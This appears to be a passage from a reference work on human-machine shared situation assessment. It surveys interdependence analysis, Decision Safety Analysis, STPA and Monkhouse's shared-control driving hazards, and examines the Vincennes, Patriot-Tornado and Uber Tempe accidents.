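Interdependence analysis turns these ideas into questions that a designer can answer. It breaks joint work into smaller activities and asks who can perform each one, who could help, and what the partners would need from each other. The answers lead to three kinds of requirement:

- Observability: a partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. The officer can see how the system has classified the vessel, and the system can receive her view.
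- Predictability: a partner can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. The officer knows that the system will hold course for another two minutes.
- Directability: a partner can influence what the other does. The officer can correct the classification as well as the rudder.

These requirements cover what human and machine partners must each be able to do for the other while they work, whereas levels of automation specify who does the work at each stage.

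Johnson, Vignati and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition then developed the joint activity graph, a format that software can run. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) describes each activity in the graph as having five parts, (J, s, I, O, B). J is the set of smaller activities that make it up, the synthesis function s determines how their results combine, I and O are its inputs and outputs, and the bindings B connect the output of one activity to the input of another. For example, going to lunch consists of eating and paying, and it succeeds only if both succeed, so s is a logical "and".

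For the ship, "pass the vessel ahead" might consist of "predict its movement", "choose a course" and "steer". A binding carries the prediction to the choice of course, so nobody can complete that choice without a prediction. If the officer reports that boats in the area put out nets at dusk, the graph shows that this information matters to the prediction, and so to whoever is working on it. The JAG Engine, the software that runs the graph, tracks who is taking part in each activity. Members can then send news only to those it concerns.

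The most useful feature for a shared assessment is what the researchers call team synthesis. Several members may perform the same activity and produce different outputs, like students working together on a single test question, and the team then has to reconcile those outputs into one. The officer and the system could both perform "predict its movement", and the designer would have to specify what happens if the officer's answer is "stops to fish" and the system's is "gives way". Neither a single loop nor Blaha's pair of loops includes this reconciliation step.

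A designer can still choose a bad rule for the step. Averaging makes sense for two estimates of a weight but not for two kinds of behaviour. A rule that picks the more confident answer would produce a course but hide the disagreement. To produce a shared assessment, the rule would have to detect conflicting outputs, show both partners the conflict and give them a way to resolve it.

The level of detail also affects how teammates can help. *Interdependence design principles in practice* uses the example of grabbing an object. A machine may break this into finding the object and planning an approach, so that others can help with either. For a person, the designer may leave it as a single action, which gives teammates little to observe, predict or direct. Similarly, a graph that treats the officer's judgement of the vessel as a single activity would show its result but not her knowledge of the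 fishing bank.

Partners also have to choose how to stay informed. If two people share a hammer, the one waiting can either watch for the other to put it down or ask to be told. Watching takes attention and fails if the watcher looks away, while a notification takes effort from both but frees them to do other things. For an officer on the radio to the harbour, a notification that her assessment conflicts with the system's would be safer than a label she has to keep checking.

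The researchers tested joint activity graphs in a modified game of capture the flag, in simulation and with real hardware. Each team had three flying drones and three smart mines, which the drones carried into position on the ground. The drones had to outnumber an opponent to disable it, and they could see only a short distance, which made sharing information worthwhile. The game required many kinds of cooperation, so it was a demanding test of coordination. But all the team members were machines, so the game could not test whether a person would understand a machine's prediction, or whether a machine could learn what a person expected but had not said.

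### Can a machine share awareness at all?

Stanton and colleagues are willing to credit a gas analyser with awareness. By contrast, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that people and intelligent machines can't truly share awareness, at least in the near future.

Situations theory separates reality, an agent's domain of awareness (what it takes in from reality and keeps up to date), and its perspective (what it understands of the situation). The theory represents the gaps between them as "abstraction distances". An agent reduces one distance, A′(d), by exploring, which means gathering new information, and another, A″(d), by exploiting, which means making more of the information already available. Together these distances make up A(d), the complexity of the situation for that agent. An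 officer explores when she turns a camera on the vessel ahead, and exploits when she connects the vessel's speed with the time of day. The distances help to separate disagreements caused by missing information from those caused by different use of the same information, but Humr and colleagues give no procedure for measuring the distances.

They add a domain of counterfactuals, the what-if scenarios an agent uses to test its understanding before it acts. They then give three reasons why machines fall short.

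One problem is a lack of requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for the range of responses a system needs, which must be at least as large as the range of disturbances in its environment. A machine with a few sensors takes in only part of the situation, its filters may suppress something important, and the human may not know what the machine has missed. This is a good reason to be careful about relying on a machine's picture of the situation, but the officer and the system could still agree on a particular point, because they need only enough information between them to predict one vessel's movement.

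They also argue that machines cannot reason counterfactually. They cite a drone that always took off from the same spot, wore a hollow in the runway and eventually got stuck in it. Mining trucks likewise deepened their tracks until engineers programmed them to vary their routes. These machines did not predict the effects of repetition. But a route planner that simulates several courses already answers a limited kind of what-if question, and the engineers fixed the trucks' problem without giving them general counterfactual reasoning. The argument gives us more reason to find out which what-if questions a machine can answer than to conclude that it can't answer any.

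The remaining reason, that a machine has nothing at stake, doesn't rule out shared assessment, because a shared interpretation doesn't require a shared risk. An officer ashore will not drown if the ship sinks, but she can still agree with the officer on board about what a fishing boat will do. Humr and colleagues use the term "algedonic feedback" for signals of pain or pleasure that regulate a system. A soldier under threat feels fear until the threat has gone, while an autonomous system risks nothing comparable. This difference may well affect trust, and Humr and colleagues cite a report that most pilots would not want to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous wingman.

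Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Humr and colleagues require equal comprehension, risks and goals, which many human teams would also lack. Stanton and colleagues require only that a device hold relevant information, which even a thermometer does. A shared assessment requires more than holding relevant information, but it does not require the machine to fear the consequences.

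### The reply from loop modellers

An engineer who prefers loop diagrams can object that team-level accounts are harder to turn into a design or a test. A diagram has a few steps and exchanges, and she can write a requirement for each, such as a maximum delay for the message to the officer. A network of 64 knowledge objects gives her a lot to consider, but she can't tell from it which display to change. The National Academies partly support this objection, reporting that some researchers found common-ground methods difficult to apply and lacking in measures. However, their main source on this point dates from 2003, and they recommend Endsley's measures instead, so they are not neutral in this comparison.

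The objection is strongest against distributed situation awareness, whose developers still hoped in 2006 to use their networks for prediction. It is weaker against joint activity graphs, which software can execute, and against back briefings, which soldiers already use. The review *State-of-Science* recommends choosing a model of individual, team or system awareness to fit the problem. A designer can also combine models. For the ship, she could use a paired-loop diagram to locate an exchange and interdependence analysis to decide what the exchange must contain.

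The designer could then test the result by pausing a simulation just after the vessel ahead slows down. She would ask the officer what the vessel will do next and what the navigation system predicts, then compare both answers with the system's log. If the officer knows that her prediction differs from the system's, she can repair the mismatch. If she wrongly believes that they agree, the exchange has failed, even if the ship is on a safe course. In runs without a pause, the designer could measure how long the officer takes to notice the conflict and whether her correction changes the system's prediction or only its course.

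## Safety models built on understanding and control

A paused simulation can show whether the officer and the navigation system share an assessment, but only at the moments a designer thought to test. Safety engineers instead start with the accident they want to prevent, such as a collision with the fishing boat, and look for the actions and beliefs that could lead to it.

Some safety models keep a four-stage cycle but replace "orient" with "understand". Others use STPA, a hazard analysis method that the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STPA represents controllers, the things they control and each controller's model of those things, but has no decision cycle.

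### Sense, understand, decide, act

Researchers at the University of York describe an autonomous system as an agent that senses its surroundings, understands them by building a model of the environment, decides how to respond, and acts. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, use these stages to explain how accidents happen. Their diagram has three routes from sensors to actions:

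- A person forms a mental model from the sensor information and chooses an action.
- Conventional software processes the information and follows rules that its designers fixed in advance, while a person oversees it.
- An autonomous system builds its own model of the environment and selects an action without human oversight.

Some of the possible actions lead to an accident, so designers place checks, called barriers, along each path from error to accident. On the ship, a second radar could catch a sensing error, a question to the officer could catch a misunderstanding, and a limit on sharp turns could catch a bad decision. An accident happens when an error gets past every barrier on its path.

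Osborne and colleagues focus on the autonomous route because it removes a barrier that other systems rely on. People can use general knowledge to react sensibly to situations nobody planned for, whereas a machine's competence is usually narrow. But the diagram shows human and machine understanding as alternatives. A human-autonomy team has both, so an analyst would have to add the exchange between them to the diagram.

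### Comparing beliefs with the world

Osborne and colleagues turn the model into a procedure called Decision Safety Analysis. They tried it on small robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building. One of the dangers is a blind corner, where a robot cannot see what is coming. The analysis has five steps:

1. Identify the features of the environment that matter to the task. Here they are a blind corner and an object in the robot's path.
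2. Identify each decision and the options available. The robot controls only its speed and direction, so it can continue, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait.
3. Combine every option with the real state of the world and with the robot's belief about that state.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination and write down the hazardous ones in a standard form: what the system is doing, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision.
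5. Define mitigations. Among other measures, the team required robots to slow to 0.25 metres per second near blind corners and the building's management system to enforce lower speeds there.

The following rows from their analysis show what the comparison in step 3 adds:

| Blind corner present? | Robot believes there is one? | Robot's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision |
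| Yes | No | Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, though perhaps less severe |
| Yes | No | Take another route | Safe, but based on a wrong understanding |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Potentially unsafe, because the stop is sudden |

In the third row, the robot stays safe by luck. A record of its movements would show nothing wrong, but the analysis reveals a mistaken belief that could cause an accident next time.

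The team derived 32 safety requirements, three for the building's management system and the rest for the robots. To check the result, they also did a full HAZOP-UML study, in which analysts apply guide words such as "no" or "late" to every element of a system diagram. It produced 834 lines of analysis but no further requirements for the robots. This suggests that starting from decisions saves work, although the same researchers did both analyses and compared them on only one robot system. They had not yet applied the decision-based procedure to people and robots working together on a task.

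A designer could extend it to the ship by adding a column for the officer's belief. For the question "Will the vessel ahead stop in our path?", the true answer, the system's answer and the officer's answer can each be yes or no, which gives eight combinations. Both partners are right in two of them, both are wrong in two, and they disagree in the other four.

These eight rows don't show whether the partners know they agree or disagree. To show that, the designer would also have to record whether each partner believes the other agrees, which raises the number of combinations to 32. With four options for steering, the table would have 128 rows for a single question. She could shorten it by first examining the rows in which one or both partners wrongly assume agreement, since neither partner then has a reason to check.

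### York's guidance on human interaction

The York group also publishes *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) for engineers who have to argue that an autonomous system is safe. Most of the changes in version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, concern verification, so its approach to decisions is largely unchanged from the first issue of July 2022.

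The guidance allows for shared responsibility. A person may perform part of a task or may monitor the system and intervene, and engineers should define clearly who is responsible for what. However, this advice appears in an explanatory note and is not a requirement, for which the guidance reserves the word "shall".

To find hazardous scenarios, engineers first define what the system interacts with, including people who have no part in its task. An office robot, for example, will meet visitors as well as the person waiting for a package. Engineers then break each operating scenario into steps and mark the understanding points, where the system must answer a yes/no question such as whether an obstacle is in its path, and the decision points, where it chooses what to do.

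As in the robot study, engineers compare the system's belief with the world for each option. In one example, an insulin pump correctly registers a rise in a patient's blood sugar but keeps the infusion rate unchanged. The pump's error is in its decision rather than its understanding, much like that of the Birmingham controller, who understood the fuel emergency but left another aircraft in front.

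Hawkins and colleagues then leave the belief out of the final description of the hazardous scenario. They regard it as a possible cause of failure, so the scenario contains only the task, the state of the environment and the decision. This makes sense for describing danger, because the ship's course endangers a fishing boat whatever anyone on the bridge believes. But a disagreement that hasn't yet led to a bad decision will not appear in the list of scenarios. Engineers who want to protect the shared assessment need to keep the tables of beliefs as well.

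Those tables include the system's belief but not that of a person working with it. In the guidance's table, a robot that is unaware of an object cannot choose to steer around it, so the analysts mark that combination as impossible. In a team it is possible, because the officer can steer around a vessel that the navigation system has missed. The guidance deals separately with moving into and out of the conditions a system was designed for, including planned periods of human control.

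### Understand instead of orient

The two cycles look almost identical, since "sense" corresponds to "observe" and "understand" to "orient". The York analysts, however, narrow "orient" to a model of the environment that can be right or wrong, and they compare that model with the true state. Boyd's diagram has no such comparison, although he did call action a "test".

The narrower stage is easier to analyse, but it leaves out much of what Boyd meant by orientation. A yes/no answer cannot capture an officer's years of experience on the fishing bank, and the York diagram has no arrow showing how her expectations influence where she looks. The model does include prior information as an input alongside the sensors, so an analyst could list the system's charts and the officer's experience there.

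The boundary between understanding and "decide" also matters, though Hawkins and colleagues admit that it can be hard to draw. They classify detecting an object as understanding and choosing to slow down as a decision. The officer and the navigation system both detect the slowing vessel but disagree about what it will do next, so the question "Is there a vessel in our path?" would not reveal their disagreement. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) places predicting other road users' movements in "decide", whereas Endsley's situation awareness includes projection and the NASA scale puts prediction under "orient".

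An analyst can use either cycle as long as she explicitly asks about predictions. If she treats prediction as part of deciding and examines only each partner's understanding of the present, she will miss the disagreement on the ship.

### How STPA works

STPA models a system in terms of controllers, each of which acts on something, receives feedback about it and adjusts its next action. A controller may be a person, a computer or an organisation. In this model, accidents happen when control is inadequate, even if no part has failed.

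For the ship, the analysis would run as follows:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst names the losses that matter, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a course that passes too close to another vessel.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Controllers go above the things they control. Arrows down represent control actions, such as rudder orders, and arrows up represent feedback, such as radar tracks. The officer and the navigation system both control the ship, and they also exchange information.
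3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each action and asks in what circumstances it would be hazardous.
4. **Find loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why a controller might take each unsafe action, or why a safe one might not have the intended effect. The answers become safety requirements.

Step 3 uses four standard prompts. Applied to a turn to starboard, they give results such as these:

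| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The ship holds course although the vessel ahead has stopped in its path |
| Provided | The ship turns towards another vessel on its starboard side |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The ship begins to turn when it no longer has room to respond |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The ship straightens before it has cleared the fishing nets |

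The process model matters most in step 4. It contains the controller's beliefs about the present state of the process it controls, how that process behaves and what will affect it. Feedback updates these beliefs, and the controller uses them to choose its next action.

Suppose the navigation system's process model includes the entry "vessel ahead is giving way", but the vessel has stopped to fish. Holding course would be correct if the entry were true, but here it is unsafe, even though the radar, software and rudder all work. The analyst then asks how the entry came to be wrong and what feedback could correct it. The officer also has a process model, which should include beliefs about the navigation system as well as the sea. If she wrongly thinks the system is about to turn, she may wait for it to do so.

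### The driver missing from the vehicle model

Monkhouse, an engineer at the vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, studied cars in which a driver and an automated system share the driving. Her use of "shared control" covers both acting at the same time and taking turns, though some researchers reserve the term for acting at the same time.

Her interest came from a weakness in how the car industry assesses risk. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, considers controllability, the likelihood that a driver can keep control after something goes wrong and so avoid an accident. This works when the driver is steering and paying attention, but is much less reliable when the driver has been watching the car steer itself for an hour. In a workshop she ran in 2017, 41 specialists in functional safety and related fields raised this problem and asked for hazard analyses that cover the driver,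 the vehicle and its surroundings together.

She developed her own model by examining and combining three existing ones:

- The vehicle control model of the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) links the driver's control to the vehicle's behaviour on the road. It has a single place for driver control, which automation splits between two agents. She also found that it lacked feedback from the vehicle's behaviour to the driver's control and strategy.
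- John Michon's model of driving has three levels: strategy, such as choosing a route; manoeuvring, such as negotiating a junction; and control, such as moving the steering wheel. It was written for human drivers.
- A model by Robert Schubert and Marcus Obst describes how an automated car's sensors supply information to its driving functions. It helped her fit automated functions into Michon's levels.

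Her Enhanced Vehicle Control Model places both the driver and the automation at all three levels. It adds blocks for sensing, for models and perception, and for error, which is the difference between what an agent expects and what it now perceives. A large error can make an agent reconsider its steering, manoeuvre or whole plan.

The error block can also represent differences between the driver's perception and the automation's. Her example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. When a car in the next lane is about to cut in, an attentive driver notices early cues and prepares to brake, but the automation does not react until the other car is well into the lane. In the meantime, the driver's assessment of whether the lane ahead is clear differs from the automation's, and the driver may take over before the automation detects a problem.

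Monkhouse lists the OODA loop, sense-plan-act and sense-understand-decide-act as frameworks for describing decisions by people and machines, but she does not develop the OODA loop. She uses sense-understand-decide-act to think through how loss scenarios arise, and takes the structure of her model from the three sources above. Her thesis therefore supports the view that safety analysis can start without an OODA loop, but it does not test the loop against her model.

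### Two controllers with different process models

Monkhouse uses her model as the control structure for a version of STPA. Before looking for unsafe actions, the analyst lists the driving skills a feature needs, such as keeping position in the lane or avoiding obstacles. For each skill, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and who must keep the vehicle safe. These may be different agents, so the entries show where a misunderstanding about responsibility could arise.

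Her main example is a highway assist system of the kind Alfa Romeo sells. It keeps the car centred in its lane and adjusts its speed, while the driver keeps a light hold on the wheel and remains responsible for safety. The analysis identified 18 unsafe control actions for steering and braking. Several occur only because two agents act on the same car.

Suppose that a large object falls from the vehicle ahead:

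1. The driver sees the object and now believes that the lane is blocked.
2. The automation has not recognised the object. In its process model, the lane is clear and the car should stay in the centre.
3. The driver steers around the object.
4. The automation registers a departure from the centre and steers back.

The driver's action and the automation's action each make sense given the assessment behind them, but together they may take the car into the object. The driver can override the system, so the danger depends on how quickly and easily the override works. An analyst who examined the driver's steering and the automation's steering separately could approve both and miss the conflict.

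The driver and the automation may also fail without struggling over the wheel. In another of Monkhouse's scenarios, the driver has seen an object far ahead and then feels the automation make a small steering correction. The driver assumes that the automation has also detected the object and is steering around it, but it is only keeping the car in the centre of the lane. The driver therefore does nothing, and the car may leave its lane or hit something.

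This is a false belief in a shared assessment. The driver sees the road correctly but has the wrong model of the automation. Feedback through the wheel makes this worse, because the same movement has two possible explanations.

A misunderstanding can also go the other way. The driver may nudge the wheel by accident, and the automation may treat this as a request to take over. It then switches off, leaving the car without lane control while the driver believes the automation is still steering. For this scenario, Monkhouse proposes requiring a specified size and duration for the movement that cancels the system, and a display that always makes clear whether the system is steering.

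The display would help after an accidental override, but it wouldn't correct a driver who thinks the automation has detected the object, because it would correctly show that the automation is steering. That driver needs to know what the system has detected in the lane ahead.

### Extending the analysis to people and teams

STPA already includes human controllers, but the phrase "wrong process model" does little to help an analyst work out how a person came to be mistaken. In a 2017 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Megan France proposed more specific questions, which Monkhouse adapts. The analyst asks whether a person might misunderstand the process's current state, its behavior or its environment. The analyst also asks how the person updates those beliefs and whether the person might choose the wrong action even if the beliefs are correct.

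In the case of the object far ahead, the driver knows that the automation is on but misunderstands its behaviour, specifically why it moved the wheel. A status light would not be enough because it would show only the automation's state.

Monkhouse draws on Hollnagel and Woods's work on joint cognitive systems to add questions about time. Her example is a request for the driver to take back control because the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing quickly. A driver who has never received such a request may be startled. One who has stopped watching the road needs time to decide whether to brake or change lane. Strong sunlight may also make the warning unreadable. In each case, the driver could act too late even if the automation sent the request correctly.

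When controllers collaborate, an analyst also has to examine combinations of their actions. If the driver and the automation can both brake, then both might brake, only the driver might, only the automation might, or neither might. Neither braking is unsafe when a stationary car blocks the road, and it can happen if the driver expects the automation to brake while the automation is designed to leave braking to the driver. Pennington's version of STPA also covers this kind of coordination. The number of combinations multiplies with each additional controller or action, so the analyst has to decide which groups depend on one another.

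Monkhouse evaluated her model, the hazard analysis and a method for presenting the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. She carried out the case studies on driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation herself, and worked with engineers at Oxbotica, a self-driving software company, on a highly automated vehicle. She describes the result as a proof of concept and calls for further work on whether engineers can use the method in ordinary product development. The studies show that the method can produce plausible scenarios for several kinds of automation, but not how many real accidents it would prevent.

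### STPA and the runway assistant

The runway-scheduling assistant from the paired-loop analysis can also serve as a test of STPA. The following analysis is this reference's own illustration.

The loss is death or injury in an accident. One hazard is an aircraft in the landing queue without enough fuel to make another approach safely if its first fails. In the control structure, the controller instructs the crews, who fly the aircraft and report their position and fuel. The assistant has no direct authority over any aircraft. It recommends a landing order to the controller and receives the controller's acceptance or rejection as feedback.

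Take the earlier case of the aircraft that reports minimum fuel in strong winds. The relevant unsafe control action is that the controller leaves it third in the queue. The two process models might contain the following:

| Question | Controller | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What does "minimum fuel" call for? | An early landing, before it becomes an emergency | No priority, because it is not an emergency |
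| Will the first approach succeed? | Perhaps not, in this wind | Yes |
| What has the other allowed for? | The assistant has the wind data, so its order must leave room for a missed approach | The controller has accepted the order, so it needs no revision |

What the last row describes can turn a disagreement into an accident. The controller is worried about the wind but assumes the assistant has allowed for it, so he or she accepts the recommendation. The assistant records the acceptance and keeps the aircraft third in the landing sequence. When the aircraft's turn comes, the crew has to abandon the approach and no longer has enough fuel for another safe attempt.

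As in the paired-loop analysis, the remedy is to expose the assumption behind the landing order. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a fixed sentence pattern for requirements, with a trigger followed by what the system shall do. In that form, two requirements would be:

- When a crew reports minimum fuel, the assistant shall display how much fuel the aircraft would have left after one missed approach.
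- When the controller enters an expected missed approach, the assistant shall recalculate the landing order and show what has changed.

The display lets the controller detect the difference, and the entry gives the assistant the information it lacks. The controller and the assistant then come close to a shared assessment on this point, provided the controller has time to read and respond.

The table below compares this analysis with the paired-loop method:

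| Cause of an unsafe landing order | With paired loops | With STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand | The general list of failure modes leads straight to it | The analyst finds it by asking why the controller might act late |
| The controller thinks the assistant has allowed for a missed approach | The analyst has to add a check on what each orient step takes the message to mean | A question about the controller's process model leads to it |
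| Both rely on the same outdated wind report | The analyst traces one source to two observe steps | The analyst asks what feedback updates each process model |
| The crew cannot follow a correct instruction in time | The diagram needs another lane for the crew | The analyst asks why a safe control action might have no effect |

The paired-loop method is better at finding defects in the machine's output. An analyst working through its questions about stability and variability would think to submit the same request twice, which STPA's four prompts would not suggest. STPA is better at finding false beliefs that arise even when every message arrives intact. An analyst could use STPA's control structure to find the hazardous beliefs, then use the paired loops to examine the messages meant to correct them.

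This comparison favours STPA in one respect, because the disagreement was known before the analysis began. STPA has a place to record what the controller thinks the assistant has allowed for, but an analyst starting with an empty table might never think to add that row.

### Objections to STPA

STPA depends heavily on the control structure and, like a paired-loop diagram, misses whatever the analyst leaves out. Too much detail is also a problem, because every control action leads to several unsafe ones and each of those to several scenarios. Some methods do not require a model of the system beforehand, including Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which Monkhouse considered.

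She nevertheless chose STPA because it makes the analyst consider the system, its operators and their environment together. She keeps the detail manageable by starting at a high level of abstraction and taking forward only the control actions that the driver and the automation share. However, an analyst also has to look at the skills that only one partner performs. In her highway example, only the driver watches the wider traffic, but what the driver sees affects whether the automation should be on.

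Process models also suit machines better than people, because machines can log their predictions. The officer's entry in the table is a guess about what a typical officer would believe, and two officers may believe different things. France's questions produce better guesses. Interviews and simulator trials could then replace some of the guesses with evidence, though neither can cover everyone who will use the system.

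A deeper objection to all the methods in this section is that they ask engineers to find hazardous scenarios before a system enters service, when a busy street or a fishing bank can produce situations that nobody imagined. One participant in Monkhouse's workshop observed that the specification of a function "cannot contain a complete description of the world". The York researchers agree that an exhaustive list of scenarios is impossible in a complex, open environment. Osborne and colleagues add that if engineers leave an important feature out of their description of the environment, the analysis may miss a critical interaction.

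Hawkins and colleagues answer that engineers can still make the unknown part smaller. They define the conditions in which the system may operate, check their scenarios against simulations and records from systems in use, and revise the analysis when they learn something new. They also plan for operation outside those conditions and design the system to adapt safely to events they did not foresee. This is a reasonable way to reduce risk, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous scenarios remain. For instance, a record of uneventful voyages provides little evidence about a situation that occurs once in ten years.

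A defender of STPA could also reply that the analyst can protect against a wrong belief without foreseeing every event. She may never have heard of boats that put out nets at dusk, but she can still ask what would happen if the navigation system were wrong about a vessel ahead. She might then require the system to always display the predicted movement of any vessel that affects its course. An officer who knows the fishing bank could use that display to correct a mistake the designer had not anticipated.

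The reply works only if somebody on the bridge can recognize the system's mistake and has time to intervene. If the officer is equally unfamiliar with the bank, meeting the requirement only shows her a prediction she has no independent reason to doubt, and she may accept it.

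## What accidents show about human and machine assessments

When a person adopts a machine's assessment without forming their own, the two appear to agree. After an accident, investigators can sometimes tell whether the person reached the assessment independently by comparing the machine's recorded data with what people saw, said and did.

Human and machine assessments can be compared using three official accident investigations, which concern the crew of an American cruiser, a missile crew in the Iraq war and the operator of a self-driving test car. A useful model of joint decision-making should help an analyst tell whether the partners share an assessment, one of them has none, their assessments conflict, or one has merely copied the other's.

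### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The airfield at Bandar Abbas served both civilian and military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those tapes with the crew's testimony. Part of the evidence concerns the identification codes that aircraft transmit when a ship or ground station queries them electronically. Flight 655 replied throughout in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. The crew associated one Mode II code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s.

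| Time (GMT) | Recorded data on Flight 655 | What people on the ship did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing instructions require |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor reports Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
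| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire while warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | A petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,300 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The code and altitude the crew believed the aircraft had differed from the recorded data. The wrong code probably came from another aircraft. To challenge a track, the identification supervisor had to set the distance from which his equipment would accept replies, and this setting did not move with the aircraft. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so he could have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

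Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which the petty officer, convinced he was watching an F-14, unconsciously made the data fit an attack. He may also have misread his console, or others may have mistaken the ranges he called out for altitudes. Three others on watch supported him, but the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted they had all reached that conclusion independently.

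The correct altitude was easy to find. During the minute of the launch, Aegis was sending it to other ships over a data link. It was also on the console in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser, but he passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude in real time.

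Several exchanges could have exposed the mismatch. The adviser could have checked the altitude before passing on a report that changed the situation so much. When the officer suggested that the aircraft was commercial, the captain raised his hand, which showed that he had heard but not what he thought of the suggestion, and nobody discussed the reasons for it. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was another source of information. One crew member there thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to or from Mecca. Another remembered that they had both told the officer in charge, who didn't recall hearing it. The captain of Sides also decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. The timeline records no message passing either judgement to Vincennes.

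A shared view of the altitude might still not have saved the airliner. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but the Chairman thought that report was unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Aegis also couldn't identify types of aircraft, so although its data contradicted the crew about the altitude, it couldn't determine whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner.

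### The Patriot battery, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. A Patriot battery uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and fires missiles to intercept them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, events ran as follows:

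1. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base.
2. Its flight path now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
3. The crew's display showed the symbol for such a missile, coming directly towards them.
4. The battery challenged the track electronically and received no reply.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

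In this accident, the crew's assessment matched the machine's. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol appeared, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and did not teach them to identify false alarms.

The crew's check added little to the computer's classification because both relied on the missing reply, which the computer already counted as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado had not replied because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

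The crew needed information from outside the battery to check the classification. The battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The investigators thought a better understanding of what was flying nearby would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

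Waiting might also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, the crew could have died waiting. The inquiry partly blamed the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required.

### The Uber test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, sets out what the system recorded and where the operator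 was looking:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to "other" and predicts a stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
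| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

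Nothing blocked the operator's view of the woman during those 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Records show a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone account throughout the trip. She said she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

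Neither partner had a correct assessment to give the other. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have told the operator that the system had detected an emergency, but Uber had decided not to sound one because it worried about false alarms and expected her to notice real emergencies herself. A message four seconds earlier, when the classification first changed, would have been more useful. But if the system often reclassified harmless objects, operators would soon have learned to ignore such messages.

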